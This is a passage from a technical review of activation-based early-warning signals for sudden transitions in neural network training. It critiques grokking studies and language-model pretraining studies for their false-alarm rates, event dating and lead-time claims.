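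The share of time spent in each state accounted for 98 percent of the variation in convergence time for modular addition, but only 9 percent for ordinary CIFAR-100 training. Hu and colleagues say that these shares don't forecast convergence time. The shares cover the whole run, including the time after convergence. A run that reaches its final state late necessarily spends less time there, so part of the fit follows from how the shares are calculated.

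Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method with five states to Pythia models of five sizes, using ten seeds per size. All but two runs passed through the states in order. The two exceptions, both of the 410-million-parameter model, entered the third state early, never reached the fourth in the usual way, and returned to earlier states. Both had loss spikes and ended with unusually low benchmark scores. Their states departed from the normal order long before the scores fell, but this doesn't show that the problem was detectable from the states earlier than from the loss.

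At that size, the shares of time in each state explained 99 percent of the variation in final scores, compared with 3 to 75 percent at the smaller sizes. With ten runs and four independent shares, a regression on unrelated numbers would explain 44 percent on average, so most of the figures for the smaller sizes mean little. Models fitted to three of the smaller sizes also identified the two bad runs, which suggests that a developer could build the model on smaller runs, which take less compute. The warning came late, because reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

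### How many false alarms to expect

An analyst who computes 4 statistics at 16 layers for 150 checkpoints performs 9,600 tests. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a run with no transition will produce 96 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in the run below 5 percent by lowering the rate allowed for each test to 5 percent divided by 9,600. If the noise is normally distributed, this raises the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations to about 4.4.

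The average of 96 false alarms holds even if the tests aren't independent, but the alarms then come in clusters. If all 64 curves were identical, the run would have an average of 1.5 false alarms, each appearing in every curve. The layers of a language model share a residual stream, so their curves aren't independent, and agreement among them is only weak confirmation of a transition.

A better approach is to treat the whole run as one test. The analyst takes several comparison runs without a transition and records the most extreme value that any statistic reaches at any layer in each run. The threshold is the highest of these values. With n comparison runs, a new run without a transition has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. Four comparison runs therefore give a false-alarm rate of 20 percent per run, and lowering the rate to 5 percent requires 19 comparison runs. This calculation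 doesn't assume that the noise within a run is normal or independent.

### What to compare the run with

Runs that never show the transition are the most direct comparison, provided they otherwise match the runs that do. Removing weight decay may prevent grokking, for example, but it also changes the scale of the activations. Seeds that fail to generalize under identical settings are better, where they exist. Even then, a screen that raises no alarms in 13 such runs could have a false-alarm rate as high as 21 percent.

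Repeated seeds that all show the transition can't be used to measure how often a screen gives false alarms, but they can be used to test whether it responds to the individual run. In Howe's 30 runs, an alarm fixed at step 5,000 would have come 650 to 2,400 steps before copying appeared. Howe's attention-head signal was more informative because it also ordered the runs by when copying appeared. A simple check is to pair each run's alarm with the transition from another run. If the lead times look just as good, the screen has only captured the typical timing.

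With only one run, an analyst can simulate comparison series. The simplest method fits the equation

x(t) = φx(t − 1) + noise

to a detrended stretch of the curve before the suspected transition, generates perhaps 1,000 series with the same φ and noise, and puts each through the same window and decision rule. The proportion that raise an alarm estimates the false-alarm rate. The autocorrelation matters a great deal. With φ = 0.9, an average over 150 records is only as precise as one over eight independent values. The simulation must also preserve the correlations between layers if the screen uses several. It will still miss effects of the learning-rate schedule. Ecologists have had similar trouble with false alarms.

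### Dating the event

Suppose accuracy rises from 0 to 1 along the curve 1/(1 + exp(−(t − 10,000)/500)), and a screen raises an alarm at step 9,500. Whether the alarm is early depends on how the analyst dates the rise:

| Rule for dating the event | Step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy passes 10 percent | 8,900 | −600 |
| Rise accelerates fastest | 9,340 | −160 |
| Accuracy passes 50 percent | 10,000 | 500 |
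| Accuracy passes 90 percent | 11,100 | 1,600 |

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, dated events by acceleration. For a curve f and a chosen distance Δ, the break is the step t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. This avoids an arbitrary accuracy threshold, although the result depends on Δ. It also uses data from Δ steps later, so it can date an event afterwards but can't raise an alarm at t.

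Chen and colleagues applied this rule to two measures in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The internal measure was how closely attention followed the grammatical links between words, and the behavioral measure was accuracy on grammar tests. The internal measure broke upwards first, followed by accuracy. Using the same rule for both makes this order more convincing than two separately chosen thresholds would. When they penalized grammatical attention during training, the harder grammatical abilities failed to appear. The internal change was therefore a prerequisite for those abilities.

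When the event falls between two checkpoints, the lead time is a range. If an ability is absent at step 5,000 and present at step 6,000, an alarm at step 4,900 has a lead time of 100 to 1,100 steps.

### Scores and axes that make progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities come from the way researchers score them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous scores create apparent jumps, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable progress. For example, suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing score is then p¹⁰:

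| Probability per token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |

Progress from 0.5 to 0.7 is nearly invisible in the second row, while the last step from 0.95 to 1 looks like a leap.

Some jumps remain even when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below the same threshold. However, late in training the loss may take many steps to cross even a narrow range, so a change that looks abrupt when plotted against loss may be gradual over training steps. Baherwani and colleagues provide more direct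 evidence, because they found jumps in the probability of the correct token within single runs. The breaks in BERT also remained with continuous scores.

The objection therefore explains some transitions but not all. Barez and colleagues also conclude this, and leave open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in the network's mechanisms. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that researchers have not looked for a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities in a well-known catalogue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a statistic tied to the mechanism must change more sharply as the network, data or compute grows.

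Activation statistics are continuous, so they avoid the all-or-nothing problem unless someone applies an alarm threshold. But a logarithmic horizontal axis can still distort their curves. Equal distances on this axis represent equal multiples, so the second half of a 143,000-step run takes up just 6 percent of an axis that begins at step 1. A quantity that grows by the same amount at every step would look flat for most of the plot and then rise sharply at the end. A change-point algorithm applied to log-spaced checkpoints has the same problem because it treats them as evenly spaced.

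Grokking plots often use a logarithmic axis because the delay can span several orders of magnitude. This can make a gradual change look abrupt, so the curve should also be plotted against the number of steps on a linear axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* does this for a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare, and reports simultaneous shifts in word length and vocabulary statistics that the loss curve doesn't show. Chen and colleagues instead plotted their curves against the size of the weights, and the breaks remained.

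### Lead time from two thresholds

In the accuracy example above, an alarm at 10 percent accuracy comes 2,200 steps before an event dated at 90 percent. This is not a prediction, because both dates come from the same curve. The problem is harder to notice when the alarm and the event come from curves with different names. Suppose the probability per token in the ten-token task rises by 0.01 every 1,000 steps. It passes 0.5 about 43,000 steps before the all-or-nothing score does, because that score reaches 0.5 only when the token probability is 0.93. An analyst could present the token probability as an internal signal with a very long lead time, although the two curves contain the same information.

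An activation statistic can falsely appear to lead in the same way if it responds earlier to a change that a simple behavioral score would also have shown. Dating both curves by the same rule, such as the step at which each has completed half its total change, removes the most obvious bias, but it wouldn't help in the ten-token task, where the curves have different shapes. The analyst also needs to try a low threshold on a continuous version of the behavioral score. Any lead that remains can be attributed to the activation statistic itself.

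### A fair test

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) shows how to test a screen against a known answer. Kakati trained small image networks without labels on pictures that a computer generated from known properties. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, these properties suddenly became harder to read from the activations. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and the effective rank rose, which people usually take as a good sign.

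Kakati dated the onset of each decline to the first checkpoint where readability had fallen by a fifth of its eventual drop, then applied CUSUM and two related methods to the loss and to statistics that needed no labels. Kakati set the thresholds using separate runs without a decline and counted an alarm as timely if it came within ten epochs before or after the onset. The best combinations of statistic, method and way of setting the threshold detected 9 of 26 declines. One of these, based on a measure of intrinsic dimension, also raised alarms in about half of the 13 runs without a decline. Effective rank detected 6 declines at best, and the loss detected 4. These results are optimistic because Kakati selected them afterwards from 162 combinations.

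Two of the detection methods did better when Kakati gave them a statistic that relied on knowing how the pictures were generated. They caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm. They had done worse with the ordinary statistics because those didn't respond distinctively to what the networks were losing.

A fair test of an activation screen would meet these conditions:

1. Choose the statistic, layers, window, threshold and direction of change on one set of runs, and test them unchanged on another.
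2. Date the event on a continuous score by a rule written down beforehand, give the range of steps that the checkpoint spacing allows, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable dates.
3. Compute each alarm only from data available at that step, including any averages used to standardize the statistic.
4. Include runs without the event under otherwise similar settings, and report false alarms per run.
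5. Report missed events and the full spread of lead times, since an average over successful alarms hides failures.
6. State how many combinations of layer, statistic and rule the analyst tried.
7. Change the learning-rate schedule in some runs to find out whether the alarm moves with the schedule or with the event.
8. Give the same tuning effort to a threshold on the loss, a fixed alarm step and a low threshold on the behavioral score, and credit the screen only with the lead time it adds to the best of them.

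## Tests on delayed generalization in small networks

Grokking is the easiest transition to test these methods on. A network that adds numbers modulo 97 has only 9,409 possible inputs, trains in minutes and usually makes one large jump in test accuracy, so researchers can repeat the run with many seeds and measure precisely when the jump happens. Two studies from 2026 report that a statistic computed on activations signaled this jump about 1,000 steps in advance.

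### Entropy of the activations

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, on a fifth of the possible problems in addition modulo 97. The network had four attention heads and used 128-dimensional vectors. In each of ten runs with different seeds, they tracked the normalized spectral entropy of the activations just before the output layer, using their probe set of 512 training examples. They dated grokking to the first evaluation at which test accuracy reached 99 percent.

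The networks fitted their training examples within about 500 steps but grokked only after 14,360 steps on average. The entropy fell in the meantime and averaged 0.609 at grokking, a value Truong and colleagues call a critical threshold. They report that in all ten runs the entropy fell below this threshold before grokking, on average 1,020 steps earlier, and that its distance from the threshold predicts how many steps remain until grokking.

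They also examined what the fall in entropy consisted of. A network can add numbers as on a clock face by representing them as sine and cosine waves. In five further runs, the match between these waves and the ten largest principal directions of the activations rose from 0.12 at the start to 0.62 at grokking. This rise suggests that the entropy fell while the network was building the mechanism that later solved the unseen problems. The match also correlated strongly with entropy, but this is less informative because any two curves that trend steadily in opposite directions are strongly correlated.

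### The threshold and the lead time

The threshold of 0.609 is an average over runs in which the entropy at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues describe the entropy as falling steadily, so in the run at 0.654 it cannot have crossed 0.609 before the network grokked. In the five further runs, the entropies at grokking were 0.607, 0.617, 0.555, 0.654 and 0.621, so three of the five networks grokked before reaching the threshold.

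The result of ten out of ten comes from a different rule. It raises an alarm when the entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over five evaluations. At the stated interval of 200 steps, this window is 1,000 steps long, about the same as the lead time. The 1,020 steps may therefore depend heavily on the choice of window. (The interval itself is uncertain. The ten runs had 1,436 evaluations before grokking, which fits an interval of 100 steps and a window of 500.)

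The lead time also depends on dating grokking at 99 percent accuracy, near the end of the rise. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a very similar transformer and dated grokking at 95 percent. Its test accuracy was already 16 percent at 3,000 steps before that point, and about 60 percent at some 750 to 950 steps before it. If accuracy rose at a similar pace in the runs of Truong and colleagues, their networks could already solve more than half of the unseen problems when the entropy alarm came, and an alarm set at 20 percent test accuracy would have come sooner. Truong and colleagues compared entropy with the size of the weights and with training accuracy, but not with test accuracy.

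### The forecast

The formula for the remaining number of steps is

ΔT = 245,000 (H − 0.609)^1.65,

where H is the current entropy.

| Entropy | Predicted steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.78 | 13,300 |
| 0.71 | 5,600 |
| 0.66 | 1,800 |
| 0.63 | 420 |

Because the exponent is above 1, the entropy falls faster as grokking approaches. At a distance of 0.01 from the threshold, it falls 4.5 times as fast as at a distance of 0.1. This is the opposite of critical slowing down, although Truong and colleagues call the result consistent with it. An exponent below 1 would mean that the entropy fell more slowly as grokking approached. Even that would not establish critical slowing down in the strict sense, because the study did not measure recovery from disturbances.

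The formula accounts for 54 percent of the variance in the remaining time. In the five further runs, a straight-line prediction from the number of steps already taken would account for only about 12 percent, so some of the formula's accuracy comes from information about the individual run.

The reported forecast errors are less impressive. When Truong and colleagues fitted the formula to nine runs and tested it on the tenth, the predicted time of grokking was off by 3.2 percent on average, or about 460 steps. But they measured this error one step before grokking, when always using the current step as the prediction would have been off by only one step.

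They also report an average advance notice of 12,370 steps, counted from the first time the forecast came within 20 percent of the true date. But at the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula predicts about 13,300 steps for any run, which is close to the average, so much of the notice reflects the typical timing. For three of the five further runs, the median date of the other four is within 8 percent of the true date. The 95 percent prediction interval, about 6,000 steps either way, is a better guide to the forecast's accuracy.

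### Interfering with the compression

Truong and colleagues tested whether falling entropy causes grokking by trying to keep entropy high during training. They mixed each activation vector with another example's, in proportions of 90 to 10, and averaged the loss on the mixed and unmixed vectors. All ten networks still grokked, but 5,020 steps later on average (p = 0.044 in a one-sided test, which a two-sided test would roughly double). In a larger experiment, they also rescaled the weights so that their overall size changed as it does in normal training. Of 30 networks, 28 grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than the ten normal runs (p = 0.00005). Truong and colleagues conclude that falling entropy, rather than the size of the weights, is the main driver of grokking.

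The second delay is statistically convincing, but the explanation is doubtful. If the two mixed examples are independent draws with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

(0.9² + 0.1²)Σ = 0.82Σ.

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so mixing doesn't itself change the entropy. It does make training harder, because the network must give the right answer with a tenth of another problem blended in. That could delay both grokking and the fall in entropy. Truong and colleagues also report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold. If so, ten networks grokked without crossing it. The larger experiment did not include a group whose weights were rescaled without mixing, so the rescaling could account for some of the extra delay. Truong and colleagues acknowledge possible side effects on the gradients and the optimizer, and don't claim to have shown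 causation in the full sense.

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether compression of the weights causes grokking. If it does, forcing a weight matrix to be low-rank from the start should make grokking happen sooner. They limited the rank by writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Because this factorization changes training even without a rank limit, they compared each limited network with one factorized the same way at full rank. Limiting one matrix to 32 directions, when the finished solution needed about 13, left the grokking time almost unchanged. Tighter limits delayed grokking or made it less reliable, and limits on the embedding matrix, which turns input numbers into vectors, stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking. They conclude that compression accompanies grokking without causing it. Compression could still be used to detect coming generalization, provided it appears early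 and only when generalization will follow.

### Compression without generalization, and the reverse

Truong and colleagues provide a clear counterexample themselves. They trained a simple feedforward network, which has no attention, on arithmetic modulo 41. It memorized its examples within 500 steps, and its entropy then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They recommend giving up on runs whose entropy stays high, and state that this rule correctly identified all their feedforward networks that failed to grok, but it would have missed this one because its entropy fell.

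They suggest that feedforward networks lack the right structure for the task. But Mehendale and Chopra trained feedforward networks that did grok on modular arithmetic, so an analyst could not use the architecture to decide which falls in entropy to ignore. Two transformers in the larger mixing experiment never grokked, and their entropy never crossed the threshold. This is encouraging, but two runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

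The alarm rule also missed events. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, all ten networks grokked after an average of 4,380 steps, but the alarm went off beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the short runs, although 4,380 steps is more than four windows of 1,000. The average entropy at grokking was 0.655 on this task, so an alarm using a threshold of 0.609 carried over from addition would typically have gone off too late. Truong and colleagues advise setting a new threshold from three to five completed runs, which is impossible for someone with a single large run.

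Mehendale and Chopra had better controls, but they measured the effective rank of weights instead of activations. Seven of their transformers memorized the training examples without generalizing. From step 4,000 on, the rank of the matrix they tracked fell by 15 to 23 percent in these networks, compared with about 60 percent in those that grokked. The size of the fall separates the two groups, but only late in training. The fall was steepest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95 percent. It began about 1,900 steps before that point, but by the time it began, test accuracy had already passed 10 percent in 28 of 29 networks.

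Mehendale and Chopra excluded the first 4,000 steps because weight decay alone shrinks the random initial weights to 2 percent of their size by then. This shrinkage lowered the rank by about 40 percent whether or not the network later grokked. Truong and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay, so some of the early fall in the entropy they measured may have the same cause. Mehendale and Chopra also tested how closely individual units' weights resembled a single wave. This measure rose before grokking in nearly every network that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did. Howe found the same fault in a label-free signal.

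Their feedforward networks show the opposite problem, because a screen for falling rank would have missed the generalization. The effective rank of the first layer stayed near 116 while test accuracy rose from 37 to 95 percent. The rank began to fall about 6,400 steps later, and it fell by only 10 percent, at a rate that depended on a minor optimizer setting.

Whether compression comes before or after generalization can even depend on one design choice. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured how much of the total fall in the embedding's effective rank was complete at grokking:

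| Network | Share complete at grokking |
|---|---|
| Transformer without normalization | 0.87 |
| Feedforward network | 0.66 |
| Transformer with layer normalization | 0.25 |

The two transformers differed only in layer normalization, which rescales each vector inside the network. The experiment used few seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain. In a larger set of feedforward networks, the compression finished about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, and the rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. A value measured at grokking can therefore be one point on a long decline. In the earlier entropy study, the ten main runs ended about 12 evaluations after grokking, while the entropy was still falling.

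### Distances between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, used a variant of the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, treating each answer as a class. This inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) is the mean squared distance between class centers divided by the mean squared distance of examples from their own class center. Golwala computed it every 100 steps on up to 1,500 held-out problems and raised an alarm when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. This threshold came from a preliminary run with a different seed.

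In all eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before the network reached 95 percent test accuracy, with an average lead of 950 steps. An alarm based on the size of the weights came 450 steps too late on average, and one based on slow changes in the gradient was erratic. The test included no control networks that memorized without generalizing, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

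The method also needs the correct answers to the held-out problems, and anyone who has them can simply measure accuracy. In a separate test of early stopping, Golwala recorded the accuracy 200 steps after the alarm:

| Alarm step | Grokking step | Test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,800 | 35.2% |
| 4,000 | 5,200 | 31.6% |
| 4,400 | 5,100 | 36.5% |
| 3,900 | 5,900 | 7.1% |
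| 3,500 | 3,700 | 99.3% |

Random guessing would give a test accuracy of about 1 percent, so all five networks were already generalizing to some extent shortly after the alarm. A low threshold on test accuracy might have given nearly as much warning.

The other lead times come from single runs. The alarm came 400 steps before grokking for addition and 2,900 steps before it for division. With 40 percent of the problems in the training set, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50 percent it came at the same step. Golwala suggests that the reorganization and the jump in test accuracy coincide when data are plentiful. But these two networks grokked at about step 3,000, when the method was still recording its baseline, so it could not have warned of either event.

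The longest lead was 14,800 steps, on the rearrangement task, where the network grokked at step 20,200. The alarm based on weight size came too late in nearly every other run, but on this task it came 12,600 steps before grokking. Because there was only one seed and no failed runs for comparison, both alarms could reflect changes unrelated to grokking.

The threshold also depends on the size of the probe set. With 97 classes and 1,500 problems, each class has about 15 examples. Even if the classes do not differ, their measured centers will differ by chance, giving a ratio of about 2/(15 − 1), or 0.14. From that baseline, the alarm goes off when real differences between classes make up about 9 percent of the variance. With ten times as many examples, 1 percent would be enough, and the alarm would go off earlier in the same run.

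Golwala also reports, as evidence of a phase transition, that the variance of the ratio dropped 1,696-fold after grokking, but the other figures contradict this. The standard deviation was 122 percent of the mean before grokking and 62 percent afterwards, so such a drop would require the mean ratio to fall about twentyfold. Golwala instead describes the ratio as rising to a high level. The figures are consistent only if the variance increased 1,696-fold, simply because the ratio became much larger.

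### Signals from the loss surface and the path of the weights

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used the commutator defect, a signal that needs no held-out examples. It compares two runs that start from the same weights. One run takes a gradient step on training batch A and then one on batch B, and the other takes them in the reverse order. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the step lengths on A and B. It is zero if the gradients don't change as the weights change, and it grows when the loss surface is strongly curved.

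Xu tested the defect as an early warning of grokking on two language-like tasks, translating simple commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. An alarm was triggered when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting value. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 runs on the first task and in all 15 on the second. The lead time was often more than 90 percent of the time to grokking.

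These leads are long because the alarm nearly always comes early. In the bracket task at one learning rate, it came at step 200 in all three runs, which grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so it could not be used to predict which network would grok first. Xu finds that the lead time grows slightly faster than the grokking time, with an exponent of 1.18 on the command task, and treats this as a general property of grokking. But an alarm fixed at step 1,000 would produce nearly the same result. Its lead would be 1,000 steps for a run that groks at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that groks at step 100,000, an exponent of 1.17. False alarms are also a concern, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, enough to meet the tenfold condition.

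The share of the weights' movement along its main direction was less consistent between tasks. It began to fall before grokking in the bracket task but kept rising through and after grokking in the command task. A screen calibrated to the order of events in one task would therefore have been wrong for the other.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports a test with a larger control group. The signal is a change in the gaps between the eigenvalues computed from a short window of weight updates. It preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and appeared in only 1 of the 24 runs without weight decay. This is stronger evidence than successes alone, but weight decay also changes the updates directly. Runs that had the same weight decay but did not grok would show whether the signal depends on grokking or on weight decay.

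### Collapse long after grokking

A network that has grokked can later stop generalizing. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Chance accuracy for ten possible digits is 10 percent, although they describe the fall as a return to chance. They also observed a late collapse in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

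Prakash and Martin detected it with WeightWatcher, which examines weight matrices without using any data. The program randomly shuffles the entries of a matrix and computes the eigenvalues. If the entries are ordinary, the eigenvalues should lie within the Marchenko–Pastur range for random matrices. Prakash and Martin call an eigenvalue far above this range a correlation trap. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the arrangement of the entries, so a trap must come from their values, such as a few enormous weights or an average far from zero.

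The digit networks had no traps at 100,000 or one million steps. At ten million steps, they averaged 7.5 traps in the first layer and one in the second. The traps appeared as accuracy began to fall, so they could be used to detect the collapse but not clearly to predict it. The network trained with weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, but its accuracy fell only slightly. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) therefore distinguish harmless traps from harmful ones by passing random data through the network and comparing its outputs.

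A second WeightWatcher measure, the tail exponent of the eigenvalue distribution, was less reliable. In the digit networks it dropped below the supposed ideal of 2 only after accuracy had fallen, and in the transformer it rose instead.

The share of inactive units, the only activation measure in the comparison, failed to identify the collapse. It kept rising as test accuracy peaked and then declined, and had similar values at the best and worst test accuracy. The entropy and ILDR experiments all ended before 100,000 steps, so it is unknown whether activation covariance would do better.

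### What grokking can show about larger models

In these experiments, the researchers know the task, the correct answers and roughly when the jump will come. All 512 probe examples require the ability that is about to appear, whereas few ordinary texts require any one new ability of a language model. When the entropy falls in a small network, an analyst can reasonably connect the fall with addition, because the network learns nothing else. The same fall in a language model could have many explanations, because many changes happen at once.

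Success on grokking is therefore weak evidence that a screen would work on a large model. Failure is more informative, because a statistic that doesn't distinguish memorizing from generalizing networks on one known task is unlikely to do so among thousands of unknown ones. Layer normalization is a specific reason for caution, because it delayed compression in the small networks and most language models normalize their activations in some form. If normalization delays compression in language models too, falling entropy would only confirm an ability the model already had. But Truong found that a simpler normalization applied only to the embedding did not cause the delay, so the result may not apply to every design.

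Small networks are best suited to measuring false alarms, which most of these studies neglected to do. Each run took Truong and colleagues about five minutes on one graphics card. At that speed, the 19 comparison runs needed for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would take less than two hours.

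## What whole-layer covariance shows during language-model pretraining

Researchers who study language-model pretraining tend to start with the covariance of a whole layer. They track it through the run, note where it changes, and then look for abilities that changed at about the same time. Researchers who study grokking, by contrast, already know which jump to look for.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

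Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank and the decay exponent in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They computed the covariance across the last tokens of different texts. The loss fell almost without interruption, but in both families the effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was warming up, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as the variance became concentrated in the leading directions. In OLMo-2 7B, further expansion and compression followed these three phases late in training.

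Li and colleagues used released checkpoints and could not vary the warm-up, so the collapse may be an effect of the rising learning rate rather than a stage of learning. They also marked the phases on plotted curves without a rule for where one ends and the next begins. The phases are recognizable in a finished run, but nobody can yet use them to compute when to raise an alarm or how much warning it would give.

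A simple model goes through the same sequence. It turns each input into a short feature vector with one matrix, scores the possible next tokens with another, and trains by gradient descent on the usual loss. Under its assumptions, each direction grows at a rate proportional to its strength, so the gap between strong and weak directions widens. Frequent tokens separate first, and the features spread out as the model becomes more confident about them. Rare tokens separate last. By then there are no spare dimensions, so the model encodes them mostly along directions that are already strong, and the effective rank falls. The sequence occurs only if some tokens are more frequent than others and there are fewer dimensions than tokens. When Li and colleagues removed either condition, the features expanded and levelled off.

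This explanation is plausible, and it should make an analyst cautious about reading compression as a sign of a new ability, because the simple model compresses even though it has no sentences or long-range dependencies to learn.

### The abilities that accompany each phase

Early in training, after about 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B answered prompts by repeating a word or phrase over and over. To find out what models learn next, Li and colleagues compared five Pythia models with a phrase-counting program. The program finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this stretch was four tokens or shorter in 72 percent of cases, so the program captures little beyond common short phrases. The models' probabilities for the answers came to agree with the program's during the expansion.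 Agreement peaked late in that phase, then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time this agreement levelled off, and most of the improvement came during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both phases. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short-range statistics while their representations expand and learn to use longer contexts while they compress. Scoring may explain some of the difference between the two tests. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the correct answer, which can make steady progress look sudden, whereas SciQ only requires it to rank the correct option highest of four.

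The evidence for order in time is reasonably good because all five models show it, although they saw the same data in the same order and so are not five independent cases. The p-values overstate the evidence for correlation. Across the checkpoints of each run, SciQ accuracy correlated with effective rank at between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective rank was rising, so the negative sign depends on how many checkpoints come from the later phase. The p-values were also calculated as if neighboring checkpoints were independent.

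As for cause, Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Nobody has prevented a language model from compressing and then checked whether it still learns to answer the questions. They did intervene on finished models, by deleting some of the principal directions of the activations and measuring SciQ accuracy again:

| Model | All directions | Top 10 deleted | Top 50 deleted | Only top 50 kept | Only top 10 kept |
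|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.318 | 0.225 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.308 | 0.155 |

Guessing would score 0.25. Keeping only 10 of thousands of directions was bound to do damage, so the deletion columns are more informative. The models did not need the 50 directions in which their activations varied most. Those directions dominate the participation ratio and the share of the largest eigenvalue, so either statistic could change a great deal without affecting the ability tested here. The ability could also change while both statistics stayed the same.

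### A boundary between steps 256 and 512

Song and colleagues tried to locate a boundary. They gave each document two coordinates at each layer. The first, u, compares the offset of the document's mean with the variation among its tokens, and the second is the participation ratio of those tokens. A document therefore traces a path across a plane from layer to layer.

In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered a small region of the plane within the first few layers and stayed there. In 156 networks with random weights, most paths drifted away. Paths in networks with small weights usually drifted towards a state where each document's tokens are nearly identical, and those in networks with large weights towards a state where documents are hard to tell apart. Song and colleagues assigned a position to the trained region if a weighted majority of the 2,000 nearest measurements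 came from trained models.

They then measured Pythia 1.4B at 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the fraction of measurements from the second half of its layers that lay in the trained region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. The case for calling this a phase transition rests on a second quantity that jumped in the same interval. They described movement through the layers by

vₜ₊₁ = αvₜ + F(xₜ) + noise,

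where xₜ is the position at layer t on logarithmic axes, vₜ is the displacement that brought the path there, and F is the average push at that position. The coefficient α, which has no connection with the decay exponent, measures how far a path keeps going in its previous direction. It fell from about 0.54 to about −0.04. A third quantity, the rate at which neighboring paths converge, went from around zero to positive without a jump.

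The coefficient α is better evidence than the fraction of points inside a region. That fraction can jump even if the points move smoothly, because a tight cluster drifting across the border crosses it nearly all at once. Song and colleagues also reproduce α at each checkpoint by averaging two constants, weighted by the fraction of points on each side of the border. This adds little evidence, since almost any two quantities that jump between the same two checkpoints would pass the test.

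At step 0, before any training, 89 percent of the deep-layer points already lay in the trained region, so Song and colleagues' two coordinates alone would have given a false result. The paths were only passing through the region in nearly straight lines, which they could tell from α but not from position.

The result is limited evidence for phases because it comes from one run, at a time when the learning rate was still rising. Song and colleagues expect the border to sharpen in deeper networks, as physicists would want to see in a phase transition, but they have not tested this. They measure convergence between layers of a fixed network, not recovery between training steps, so the convergence measure's change of sign is not evidence of critical slowing down.

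Song and colleagues' participation ratio does support the three-phase account. In Pythia 1.4B, it dropped sharply, recovered, and declined again late in training. The pattern therefore appears within documents as well as between them. Massive activations cannot explain it here, because Song and colleagues had trimmed the tokens that carry them.

### Equal loss, different spectra

Both studies compare checkpoints within runs that other people designed. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) instead trained their own language models, with 12, 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters, and varied the batch size. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and compared the runs when they reached the same loss, which was 3.2 for most of the 12-layer models. To compare only the shapes of the activation spectra, they divided each spectrum by its total variance.

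The runs had the same loss but systematically different spectra. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, because three runs that differed only in their seeds had almost identical spectra, although Liu and colleagues tried multiple seeds for only one configuration. Most of the models used Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in all the update's principal directions. With Adam, the spectra still differed by batch size, but less.

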